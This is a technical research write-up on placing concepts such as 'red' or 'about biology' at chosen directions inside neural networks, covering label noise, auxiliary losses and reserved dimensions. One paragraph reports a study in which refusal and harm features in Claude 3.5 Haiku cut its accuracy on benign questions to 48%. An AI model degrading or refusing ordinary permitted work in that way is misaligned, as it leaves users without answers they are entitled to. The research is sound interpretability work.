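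The autoencoder experiments lacked this comparison, but overall accuracy is a weak test of whether the model still handles red itself. If the test equations use all 216 colours equally often, pure red is an operand in only 0.9% of them. A model that got all of these wrong would lose less than 0.01 in accuracy and still be within the margin. I don't expect this to happen, but ruling it out would require the accuracy on red equations.

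### Which layers to constrain

In an earlier comment on how the method might carry over to transformers, Fraser proposed anchoring at every depth by gently regularizing all of a labelled token's internal states from the start of training. The colour experiments follow this plan, except that the labels no longer identify the token.

Ordinary language models don't keep a concept in one direction at every depth. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured 17 concepts in 29 language models, the smallest with 70 million parameters. At each layer, Henry computed a concept's direction by subtracting the average activation of sentences without the concept from the average of sentences with it. Over a stretch of layers in which a concept forms, the first and last directions had an average cosine of 0.285, or an angle of about 73°. If the direction had stayed the same, estimation noise would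 have given a cosine of 0.970. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) finds that in larger models with 28 to 34 layers, including Qwen2.5-7B, steering directions for the same property are also close to perpendicular at different depths. The exception was a direction for a risk-taking persona, which kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers.

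So an anchor at every depth imposes something that training does not produce on its own. The colour model could meet this constraint without losing accuracy, but the task makes that unusually easy. After the first operand, the next token is always "+", so the model has little to compute at that position and can leave the state for "red" unchanged. In ordinary text, the state at almost every position has to turn into a prediction of the next word. Keeping part of it fixed might still reduce accuracy very little in a stream with thousands of dimensions, but the colour experiments can't show that.

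Developers could anchor the concept at one layer instead and leave the others free, but that layer might hold only part of the concept. When Henry removed a concept's direction at a single layer, the separation between sentences with and without the concept fell by 66% on average, leaving about a third of it. Removing a random direction reduced the separation by only 0.07%. *Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026), a follow-up with 28 models, found that the concept formed in more than one region of depth in 76% of the combinations of concept and model. Removing negation from GPT-2-XL at the layer where it was most distinct left 59% of the separation, and removing it at a later layer left 31%.

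Henry's own control is evidence against taking those figures to mean that there is one right layer to anchor, just after the concept has formed. The layers just after a concept had formed did better than other layers at similar depth in only 53% of cases, which is no better than chance. Later layers were better targets in general. These results are for directions found after training, and they measure separation between activations, not changes in the model's output. Fraser plans to vary the anchored layers in the next stage of the project.

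### Where red could go around the anchor

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. A single head multiplies the state it reads by two weight matrices and adds the result to the stream at another position (Bau Lab slides, 2026). The result need not point in the same direction as the original, so a head could read redness along v at the first operand and write it along another direction at "=".

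Something like this must happen in the colour model, because it predicts the answer from the state at "=", so information about the first operand has to get there. Yet with mellowmax pooling, most of the alignment with v is at the operand. The pooled design therefore shows more clearly where red is, but probably leaves much of the redness that the model uses for its answer outside the placed direction. Suppressing v only at "=" would then do little, and suppressing it at the operand, before any head has read it, is more likely to work.

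How completely suppression removes red depends on how closely the state for "red" aligns with v. Suppose that state has length one and a cosine of 0.95 with v. Suppression leaves a remainder of length √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31, and if the model then normalizes the state, the remainder returns to length one. If the remainder differs from those of other colours, a later layer can still use it to identify red.

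A concept can also affect the output by changing which positions a head reads from, without the head copying it anywhere. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku using 129 two-choice questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When a statement of harmful intent preceded the question, accuracy dropped to 48%, because features for harm and refusal together steered attention away from the correct answer. Counteracting a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. A placed concept therefore has to be suppressed before the heads compute their attention patterns, as well as before they copy anything.

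The model might also learn the concept twice. In one of the unanchored experiments, Fraser trained a model on equations that used either colour names or hexadecimal codes, in which "#f00" means red, but never both. Using probes, Fraser found a unified representation for each named colour, while the model represented and computed the codes one channel at a time. Another version of the model was also trained on equations that combined names and codes. It learned to mix colours across the two formats, but their representations stayed separate. An anchor trained on labels for "red" could therefore easily miss "#f00". Labelling both kinds of equation might bring the representations together, but Fraser hasn't tried anchoring in that model.

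### Interventions are the next step

In the anchored transformer, red aligned with its chosen direction and overall accuracy held up. This doesn't yet show that the model relies on that direction for red, because Fraser has not reported suppressing it or ablating the weights connected to it. Suppression should make answers to equations involving red nearly random and leave the other answers unchanged. The experiments also don't anchor several concepts at once or use natural language.

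The results of ablation in the autoencoder varied between random seeds. In new runs of the five-dimensional version, Fraser solved this problem by choosing a target in advance and redirecting the deleted concept to it. The colour transformer also normalizes its states, so it may need the same fix.

The next stage will test suppression and anchor an operation, such as addition, instead of a colour. Fraser then plans to have the model judge whether equations like "red + blue = purple" are true, to see whether suppression can stop it from producing an answer while leaving it able to recognize one. Later, Fraser plans to train small language models from scratch, starting with sentiment, formality and refusal.

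## How missing, wrong and coarse labels change what is learned

Both sets of colour experiments drew their labels from the same formula, so they can't show which labelling mistakes would have spoiled the placement. The theory of learning from noisy labels fills part of this gap. Suppose developers want to place "about biology" and run a cheap program over a training corpus to label its passages. The labels can be wrong in several ways:

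- Missed positives: a passage about biology gets no label.
- Random flips: some labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the text.
- Near misses: the wrong labels fall on similar passages, such as ones about medicine.
- Systematic errors: the label follows some other property, such as coming from a scientific journal.
- Coarse labels: the passage deserves its label, but only one sentence or token in it concerns biology.

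Researchers usually classify label errors by what the probability of an error depends on. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the standard definitions. Under symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. Under class-conditional noise, the chance depends only on the true class, which here means whether the concept is present. Under instance-dependent noise, it also depends on the particular example. Near misses and systematic errors are instance-dependent. Missed positives are class-conditional if the program misses passages at random, and instance-dependent if it misses the ones without technical vocabulary.

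### Label precision when the concept is rare

Label precision depends on the prevalence π (the share of examples with the concept), the recall r, and the false-positive rate f (the share of examples without the concept that get the label anyway):

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

If 1,000 of 100,000 passages are about biology, a labeler with 8% recall labels 80 of those 1,000. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also wrongly labels 99 of the other 99,000 passages, so its precision is 80/179, or 45%. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it wrongly labels only about 10, and precision rises to 89%.

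| Prevalence | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Recall ÷ false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% | 45% | 80 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.01% | 89% | 800 |
| 10% | 90% | 10% (10% of labels flipped) | 50% | 9 |
| 10% | 60% | 40% (40% of labels flipped) | 14% | 1.5 |

Symmetric flips particularly harm rare concepts. Most examples lack the concept, so most flips create false positives, which make the concept look common. In the last row, 42% of examples are labeled positive for a concept that only 10% have. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a dataset of bird photographs, where flipping 40% of the labels left most concepts with about 2,000 positive labels each, although their original frequencies differed widely.

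The first and third rows have similar precision, but in the first row an example with the concept is 80 times as likely to get a label as an example without it, while in the third it is only 9 times as likely.

### Attraction losses: missed positives and false positives

Averaged over the training data, an anchor loss with weight λ is

λ[πr(1 − v · m₊) + (1 − π)f(1 − v · m₋)]

Here m₊ is the average normalized activation of the correctly labelled examples, and m₋ is that of the wrongly labelled ones. Without false positives, the second term disappears and recall only scales the first. Halving the recall then has the same average effect as halving λ, so developers can make up for it by doubling λ, although fewer labels make the pull more erratic. If there are false positives, doubling λ strengthens their pull too, so missed positives are harmless only when there are few false positives among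 the remaining labels.

False positives make the anchor loss act on examples that lack the concept. If q is the precision of the labels, the average labelled activation is q m₊ + (1 − q) m₋, where m₊ and m₋ are the mean activations of the true and false positives. In a finished network, the direction with the lowest anchor loss would point along this average. If m₊ = (1, 0) and m₋ = (0, 1), for example, that direction is 7° away from the concept at 89% precision and 51° away at 45%. When developers place a concept, the direction v is fixed, so the activations move instead. Training draws the false positives towards v along with the true ones, and v ends up representing the mixture.

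If the false positives are random, their mean activation m₋ is roughly the average over all examples without the concept. When activations spread evenly over the sphere, that average is near zero, so the mixture of m₋ and the true positives' mean m₊ still points along m₊. Training still pulls the mislabeled examples toward that direction, though, so something else must counteract the pull.

A repulsion loss can do this. Suppose examples of some recognizable kind get the label with probability s, and an anti-subspace loss with weight μ acts on every example. Ignoring the main task, the average loss for an example with projection c on v is

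λs(1 − c) + μc²

which is lowest at c = λs/(2μ), or at c = 1 if that is smaller. So a kind of example aligns with v in proportion to how often it gets the label. In the first row of the table, passages about biology would align up to 80 times as strongly as the rest, even though more than half of the labels are wrong.

That result depends on the wrong labels being spread out. If all 99 of them fell on 1,000 passages about medicine, precision would still be 45%. But those passages would get the label 9.9% of the time, compared with 8% for passages about biology, so v would represent medicine slightly better than biology.

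### Classification losses: random flips

For a classification loss, let p be the true probability that examples with a given activation have the concept, and let each label flip with probability g. A positive label arises either from a true positive that didn't flip, with probability (1 − g)p, or from a true negative that did, with probability g(1 − p). The sum is

p̃ = g + (1 − 2g)p

If the network predicts t for these examples, its average loss is −p̃ log t − (1 − p̃) log(1 − t). The derivative is zero at t = p̃, so the best prediction is p̃ = g + (1 − 2g)p.

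With 10% of labels flipped, a true probability p of 0.99 becomes an observed probability p̃ of 0.892. With 40% flipped, it becomes 0.598. A probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and the order of the examples doesn't change as long as the flip rate g is below one half. If p depends only on the projection z · v, then so does p̃, so the direction can survive. But the best prediction becomes less confident. For the example with p = 0.99, its logit (the input to σ) falls from 4.6 with clean labels to 2.1 with 10% flipped and 0.4 with 40% flipped.

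The direction can change in practice because p̃ levels off at g and 1 − g, while the σ curve continues to 0 and 1. A linear probe can't match p̃ exactly and may tilt to compensate. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) gives an example, adapted from Long and Servedio, with three points, (1, 0), (0.5, 2.5) and (0.5, −0.5), all of them positive. A linear classifier with no offset, trained with hinge loss on clean labels, classifies every point correctly. In samples of 800 examples, its average error was 15% with 10% of the labels flipped and 42% with 40% flipped.

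Their remedy is a loss that is linear in the projection. The direction that minimizes it is the average of y · z, where y is the label, +1 or −1. Flipping labels symmetrically at rate g multiplies that average by 1 − 2g without changing its direction. On the same data, training with this loss gave no errors with up to 40% of the labels flipped.

Placement has an advantage over probing here, because the network can adjust its activations until the projection gives the flattened probabilities. van Rooyen and colleagues prove that standard classification losses tolerate symmetric flips if the model can represent any function. But such a flexible model can also memorize individual wrong labels, and the proof assumes unlimited data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) shows how far practice can fall short. It reports the accuracy of three language models fine-tuned to classify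 reviews as positive or negative:

| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

According to the formula, none of these flip rates should change which answer is best. Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with clean labels, so differences of a few points probably mean little. The drops at 40% are too large to dismiss. The experiment fine-tuned existing models and measured their answers, not the direction of any concept.

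### When most positives have no label

Real labelling programs rarely miss positives and invent them at the same rate. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out the class-conditional case. In terms of recall and false-positive rate, the probability of a positive label is

p̃ = f + (r − f)p

The examples keep their order as long as r is greater than f. With the numbers in the table's first row, a passage that is certainly about biology has only an 8% chance of a label, so a classifier that requires a probability above 50% would reject every passage, even if it ranked them perfectly. The correct cutoff is the value of p̃ at p = 0.5, which is 4.05%. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) notes that the noisy labels are enough to learn the scores, so the only difficulty is finding this threshold.

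Natarajan and colleagues offer two corrections. The first gives positive labels a weight of 1 − α and negative labels a weight of α, where α = (r + f)/2. Here α is the same 4.05%, so a positive label counts about 24 times as much as a negative one. The second replaces the loss with a combination of the positive and negative losses whose average over the noisy labels equals the clean loss. With these rates, each positive label contributes 12.6 times the loss for a positive minus 11.6 times the loss for a negative. The average is correct, but a single label can change the total a lot, so training needs more labels for a stable result.

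Natarajan and colleagues' methods reached over 88% accuracy on synthetic data with 40% of the labels corrupted. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) points out that most such corrections require the labels' error rates, which developers seldom know. Natarajan and colleagues avoid this requirement by tuning a parameter, α, on held-out data.

If there are no false positives, the problem becomes positive-unlabelled learning, where some positives have labels and everything else is an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. Setting f = 0 gives p̃ = rp, so dividing the predicted label probability by r recovers p. When the concept is clear-cut, developers can estimate r by averaging the predictions over held-out labelled positives, because p = 1 for all of them.

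An anchor loss suits this kind of data because it ignores unlabelled examples instead of treating them as negatives. A repulsion loss does act on them, including the missed positives, so it has to be weak enough for the anchor to win. (Gradient masking, another way of placing concepts, relies on the network absorbing unlabelled examples into the chosen place.)

Dividing by r is valid only if the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. For example, a program that labels biology text by searching for Latin species names will find taxonomy papers but miss a story about a child watching tadpoles. The concept that training places is then closer to "obviously about biology" than to "about biology". Increasing λ won't help, because the missed examples differ from the labelled ones.

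### Near misses and systematic errors

When error rates vary between examples, the same reasoning gives

p̃(x) = r(x)p(x) + f(x)[1 − p(x)]

for each example x. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, ask when p̃ still puts examples in the right order. One sufficient condition is that the error rates depend only on the projection on the true direction and are highest for borderline cases. (They also need a technical condition on the difference between the two error rates.) Then p̃ still depends only on the projection, and the direction survives.

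In one experiment on handwritten digits, labels were flipped mainly on images that were hard to classify as 6 or 7. With 30% of the labels flipped, ordinary linear regression classified 94% of test images correctly. With 45% flipped, its accuracy fell to 69%, while a method that also learns the shape of the probability curve reached 81%.

Wrong labels often do little harm when they are near misses, as most of the wrong colour labels were. If "red" means only pure red, about 15 of the 83 labels in the autoencoder experiments were correct, a precision of 18%. The placement still worked because the other labels went to similar colours, which the reconstruction task kept near red regardless of the labels.

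Labelling errors that depend on another property of the text can make a network rank texts in the wrong order. Consider a chemistry paper with a 10% chance of counting as biology and a picture book about frogs with a 90% chance. The labelling program relies on academic style, so it has 70% recall and a 50% false-positive rate on texts like the paper, but 20% recall and no false positives on texts like the book. The paper gets a biology label with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.52, and the book with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The labels carry some information about both kinds of text, because recall exceeds the false-positive rate for each, but a network that fits them perfectly will still rank the paper as more likely to be biology.

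A similar calculation shows how the direction rotates. Suppose the first axis of activation space represents biology and the second represents academic style, each with value 1 if present and 0 if absent. Among labelled passages, 60% are about biology and 90% are academic, so their average is (0.6, 0.9). Among unlabelled passages, the shares are 5% and 10%, so their average is (0.05, 0.1). The difference between the averages is (0.55, 0.8), which is 55° from the biology axis and therefore closer to the style axis.

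More data doesn't fix this. The random error in each average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. Class-conditional errors instead mix the same two averages, m₊ and m₋, into both groups, where m₋ is now the average of all examples without the concept. If a share q of labelled examples and a share u of unlabelled ones have the concept, the difference between the groups is (q − u)(m₊ − m₋), which is shorter than with clean labels but points the same way.

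Experiments on deep networks broadly show that the structure of label errors matters, though not at every error rate. Islam and colleagues produced wrong labels by showing degraded images to several classifiers. The classifiers often labelled images with heavy pixel noise "frog" and blurred images "cat", so the errors were concentrated in particular classes. With 19% of the labels wrong, a network trained normally reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 79.1% on an existing benchmark whose errors came from imperfect classifiers labelling clean images. At much higher error rates, two popular methods for handling noisy labels failed in ways that the older benchmark had not revealed. For language models, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites an earlier finding that BERT tolerates artificial random noise but performs substantially worse with realistic errors.

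A direction can pick up an unwanted property even when every label is correct, if the property accompanies the concept in the training data. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for directions found in language models that were already trained, with up to about 7 billion parameters. In one task, the concept is whether a request is harmful, and the context is whether it is phrased directly or disguised, for example as role-play. The researchers made the context predict the label in the training data, then weakened or reversed that link in the test data. Their method fits one direction shared by all contexts plus a correction for each context, and it measured concepts more accurately than ordinary probes did when the link changed.

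The method requires knowing which context each example comes from. The closest equivalent for placing concepts would be to label biology separately in textbooks, fiction and forum posts, so that the label doesn't always appear with the same style. Nobody seems to have tried this with an anchor loss.

### When the label covers a whole passage

Multiple-instance learning is the standard treatment of coarse labels. Each label applies to a bag of instances, here a passage of tokens, and a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. If five tokens in a passage of 1,000 carry the concept, copying the passage's positive label to every token is correct for 0.5% of them. A reliable negative label is much more informative, since it means all 1,000 tokens lack the concept.

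A simple approach is to predict a probability pᵢ for each token and train the combined probability that at least one token has the concept,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

to match the passage's label. This treats the tokens as independent and is very sensitive to length. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 1%, the combined probability is 99.996%. Even at 0.01% per token, it is 9.5%. Using only the highest-scoring token avoids the accumulation, but then training depends heavily on which token happens to score highest at the start. Mellowmax, which Fraser used in the colour transformer, is a softer alternative.

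The concept "about biology" is also less localized than "red". After a transformer has read the word "mitochondria", attention can carry the topic to later positions, so many states in the passage may properly represent it. Pulling on all of these states would be partly right, but it would also pull on words that only tend to accompany the topic, such as "specimen". If half of the passages containing "specimen" are about biology, it gets the label about half as often as a word found only in biology passages.

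Fraser and Wielopolski suggest starting with labels from source metadata or an automatic labeller and applying weak regularization to every token in labelled passages. They think this may be enough because the method is robust to label noise. The colour results give this limited support, because the method tolerated missed positives and near misses, whereas metadata tends to produce systematic errors. Labelling the whole corpus with a language model would miss fewer passages, but the model could also make systematic errors.

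Low recall also makes coarse labels harder to use. Multiple-instance learning gets much of its information from bags (here, passages) known to be negative. If only 8% of biology passages have a label, an unlabelled passage may still contain the concept, so it isn't safe to treat all its tokens as negatives.

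## When an auxiliary loss costs capability and when it helps

An auxiliary loss trains the same weights as the main loss, so their gradients can push a weight in opposite directions. How much performance on the main task drops depends on the angle between the gradients, their relative size, and whether any setting of the weights makes both losses low.

### One step on two losses

Let g be the gradient of the task loss, which is the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest, and let h be the gradient of the auxiliary loss. A training step of size η moves the weights by −η(g + λh). To first order, the task loss changes by the dot product of g with this step:

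−η(|g|² + λ g · h)

The |g|² term is the progress that the task would make alone. The second term adds to it or subtracts from it, depending on the sign of g · h. Here are four cases with η = 0.01, λ = 1 and g = (2, 0):

| h | g · h | Change in task loss | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | −0.06 | Faster |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.04 | None |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | −0.02 | Slower |
| (−3, 3) | −6 | +0.02 | Gets worse |

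In a network with millions of weights, two unrelated gradients are nearly perpendicular, so an auxiliary loss unrelated to the task should usually fall close to the second row.

The effect of an auxiliary loss at a single step is a poor guide to where training ends up. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one parameter θ, a task loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². If training starts at θ = −20, both losses push θ upwards until it passes zero, and then they oppose each other. If the auxiliary loss is multiplied by λ, they balance at θ = 10/(1 + λ), where the task loss is [10λ/(1 + λ)]². That is 25 for λ = 1, 0.83 for λ = 0.1 and 0.01 for λ = 0.01. When λ is small, this remaining task loss grows roughly with λ², so cutting λ tenfold makes it about a hundred times smaller.

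An auxiliary loss permanently reduces capability only if no setting of the weights minimizes both it and the task loss. Moving red onto the direction v doesn't have to reduce capability, because the task doesn't constrain the orientation of the residual stream, so training can rotate red into place. Keeping everything else off v does restrict the network, and no rotation can achieve it if the network was using all its dimensions.

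### When one example in a thousand has a label

An anchor loss acts only on labelled examples. If these make up a share s of the data, and h is the average gradient of the anchor loss on a labelled example, each training step changes the task loss by −η(|g|² + λs g · h). With s = 0.001, the anchor loss slows the fall in task loss by only 0.15%, even in the worst case in the table.

Labelling only a small share of the examples does not reduce any harm that anchoring does to performance on those examples. If anchoring raised their task loss by 10%, the average over all examples would rise by only about 0.01%, so the overall loss could hide the damage, as overall accuracy could in the colour transformer.

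Scarce labels also make the anchor's pull vary widely between batches. If one example in 1,000 is labelled, a batch of 64 has a 6% chance of containing a label, and the anchor gradient's standard deviation between batches is about 1/√(64 × 0.001), or four times its average. The roughly 83 red labels in the colour autoencoder would have fallen in about 80 of the 1,501 batches. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the average would take batches of 100,000 examples.

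Two details of the training code can make a rare loss term stronger than its share of the data suggests. The first is how the anchor loss is averaged. If the code averages it over only the labelled examples in a batch of 64, a lone label's gradient is 64 times as large as it would be if averaged over the whole batch. The second is Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent root-mean-square size of its gradient. If only the anchor loss moves a weight, and does so in 6% of batches, the average gradient is 6% of its full size. But the root mean square is √0.06, or about 25%, so the average update is also about 25% of full size. Weights that the task also moves don't get this boost, because the task's gradients dominate the divisor.

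Repulsion losses act on every example, so rarity doesn't limit the harm they can do to the task. They are more likely than the anchor to reduce general capability, while the anchor is more likely to harm performance on the concept itself.

### Managing the conflict

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when their cosine is negative. The sum of conflicting gradients is still the right direction for reducing the sum of the losses, so conflict is not harmful in itself. Yu, Kumar and colleagues expect harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply, because the first-order estimate then overstates the gain for the dominant task and understates the damage to the other.

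Their method, PCGrad, removes from each conflicting gradient its component along the other. The task gradient becomes

g′ = g − (g · h / |h|²) h

and h changes in the same way. For g = (2, 0) and h = (−3, 3), this gives g′ = (1, 1) and h′ = (0, 3). The table compares PCGrad with some alternatives on the same two gradients, again with η = 0.01.

| Method | Combined gradient | Change in task loss | Change in auxiliary loss |
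|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1, 3) | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Fixed weight, λ = 0.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Drop h when it conflicts | (2, 0) | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| PCGrad | (1, 4) | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Project h only | (2, 3) | −0.04 | −0.03 |

Du and colleagues propose dropping the auxiliary gradient whenever it conflicts with the main task's gradient, and prove that the main task then reaches a local minimum if the steps are small enough. In one experiment, an image network learned to recognize one kind of object, with recognizing a second kind as the auxiliary task. When the two were dissimilar, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, ordinary joint training was less accurate than training on the main object alone. Their rule recovered the lost accuracy, but it didn't start dropping the auxiliary gradient until around step 15,000, which they partly attribute to noisy estimates of the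 cosine similarity between the two gradients.

This rule suits an auxiliary task whose only purpose is to help the main one. In concept placement, the auxiliary loss is a goal of its own, and dropping it whenever the gradients conflict could leave the concept where it was. The cosine is also noisier when labels are rare, because the auxiliary gradient often comes from a single example. If the cosine's sign were random, the rule would discard half of the labels, which on average has the same effect as halving λ.

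PCGrad can get stuck when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because projection then leaves nothing of either. In the one-weight example, this happens whenever θ is between 0 and 10, so training stops just past θ = 0 with a task loss of about 100, four times the loss under the plain sum. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses, PCGrad reaches either the optimum or a point of exact opposition, and argue that small-batch noise makes exact opposition unlikely in practice. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its behaviour hard to analyse in general.

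Researchers disagree about whether special multi-task optimizers are worth using. Yu and colleagues reported a gain of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. But Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that a plain sum of losses with standard regularization matched or beat the special optimizers. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained translation models of 120 million parameters from English into both French and Chinese. PCGrad and four other special optimizers gave results on the same trade-off curve between the two languages as fixed loss weights. Computing a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Making the model deeper slowed training by a similar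 amount but improved translation into both languages.

*Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025) reached a more mixed conclusion. On images of street scenes, equal weights performed about as well as a specialized optimizer until Gama and Grassi added a third task and raised the number of object classes from 7 to 19. Tuned fixed weights could still compete, but they know of no way to predict good weights accurately. One clue, from *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025), is that good weights tend to make the tasks' gradients similar in size. By that rule, λ would be 0.47 in the table above.

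Fixed loss weights seem the sensible default for placing a concept, but the good results with them depend on tuning, which requires training many models. Developers who can pretrain a large model only once would have to choose λ, the auxiliary loss's weight, on smaller models and hope the same value works for the large one. They also want the smallest λ that puts the concept where they intend, rather than an even balance between the losses.

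### Measured costs and the use of schedules

Language models already train with auxiliary losses for other purposes, and some of these are known to reduce capability. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its sub-networks, and developers often add a loss that spreads the tokens evenly. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, replaced this loss with a direct adjustment to the routing scores. Perplexity fell from 9.56 to 9.50 in a model with 1 billion parameters and from 7.97 to 7.92 in one with 3 billion. Both drops are about 0.6%, compared with a baseline whose loss weight they had chosen as a reasonable compromise between load balance and performance. The adjustment also balanced the load better, so the auxiliary loss's gradients may not explain the whole difference.

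Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens at once, can reduce capability much more. *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2025) measured prediction error in bits per byte. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the error on the next token rose from 1.08 with ordinary training to 1.12 with two targets and 1.19 with four. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it rose from 1.03 to 1.06 and 1.12. Starting with four targets and removing one after each quarter of training eliminated about two thirds of the increase in error in both models.

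The same schedule beat ordinary training when the tokens were single bytes, with errors of 1.12 against 1.14 in the smaller model and 1.05 against 1.07 in the larger one. Aynetdinov and Akbik attribute this to the next few bytes being much easier to model together than the next few words. So the same kind of auxiliary loss can hurt or help depending on how hard the extra targets are for the model to predict.

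These results favour switching a concept loss off before training ends, if the concept then stays in place. Starting the loss late may also help. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) found in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* that a geometric prior worked better between 5% and 40% of pretraining than from the first step. A constant weight may also be unsuitable if the loss behaves differently later in training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a loss that kept labelled concepts independent of the rest of the representation became unstable late in pretraining, as the model came to rely on its own concept predictions.

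### Is there a critical period?

The historical argument for intervening early in training comes from image classifiers. Achille, Rovere and Soatto's *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017) trained networks on blurred images, then on sharp ones for another 160 epochs (passes through the data). If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as without it. When the images were blurred for only 40 epochs at various points in training, the damage was greatest around epoch 30, and late blurring had almost no effect. The paper concluded that a network forms strong connections early and then loses much of its ability to reorganize them.

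If the same holds for concepts, developers should place them before the network settles on another arrangement, but the experiments support this only weakly for abstract concepts. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the class labels early in training did no lasting harm, and "about biology" is probably closer to a class label than to fine detail in an image. The effect of these critical periods may also be reversible. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect in a similar network, then nearly eliminated it by resetting the learning rate to its initial value once the images were sharp. This suggests that placing concepts later could also work, though with larger changes to everything else.

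Early intervention also carries a risk when the labels are poor. Pawlak corrupted the images of only some classes early in training. The final networks often mistook images of other classes for the corrupted ones, although overall accuracy could remain high. Pawlak did not corrupt labels, but wrong concept labels early in training could plausibly have a similar lasting effect.

### What a reserved dimension takes away

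Even if the two gradients never conflict, reserving k of the d dimensions for k concepts leaves d − k for everything else. One dimension is 20% of the space in the five-dimensional autoencoder, 1.6% in the colour transformer and 0.02% in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions.

Those percentages understate the cost if the network stores more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A short calculation shows how many could fit. Two random directions have a cosine beyond ±ε with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so a set in which every pair stays within ±ε must exist as long as N²e^(−dε²/2) is below 1, or

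N < e^(dε²/4)

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this formula guarantees about 28,000 directions, which falls to about 21,800 after reserving 100 dimensions. Reserving 2.4% of the dimensions therefore removes 22% of the guaranteed directions, whereas 100 concepts that shared the space would occupy less than 0.4% of them. The formula gives only a lower bound, and a network might not need that many directions. In the 64-dimensional colour transformer, the bound doesn't guarantee more directions than dimensions.

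The drawback of sharing is that v is not exclusive to one concept. If 50 unrelated features of strength 1 are active, they typically add noise of about √(50/4,096) = 0.11 to the projection on v. Suppressing v also removes 1% of the squared length of any feature whose cosine with v is 0.1, which is a small effect on each feature but applies to thousands of them.

The capability lost to exclusive dimensions may grow faster than the number of concepts. A network that gives up one dimension can drop whatever is least useful, but giving up each further dimension removes something more useful. The number of pairs of concepts also grows quickly, from 45 for ten concepts to 4,950 for a hundred, and pairs that occur together in text, such as biology and medicine, may be hard to place at right angles. Gama and Grassi's results point in this direction, since adding tasks and classes strained the shared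 network more than shrinking it did.

### From deep supervision to multiplication

Training hidden layers directly is an old idea. In *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014) attached a classifier to every hidden layer of an image network and trained each classifier to predict the image's class. At the time, deep networks were hard to train because gradients faded or exploded as they passed back through the layers. To limit competition with the main loss, each hidden layer's loss switched off once it fell below a threshold, and its weight could also shrink over time. An anchor loss could use a threshold too. If it were 0.1, the loss would switch off once an activation was within 26° of v.

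Residual connections and normalization have since made deep networks easier to train, but the retrospective *Beyond the Final Layer* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists later uses of deep supervision in object detection and medical imaging. *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (2018) came closer to concept placement by assigning each concept to a chosen hidden layer. This fixes a concept's depth but not its direction, because the network also learns the readout.

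Recent language models use deep supervision for other purposes. *Telescopic Language Models* (2026) trains a model to predict the next token from every depth, so users can cut it off at any layer. In *SimReg* (2026), however, applying a loss on the similarity between token representations to the intermediate layers of a 1-billion-parameter model brought negligible gains, and applying it to the last layer alone was enough.

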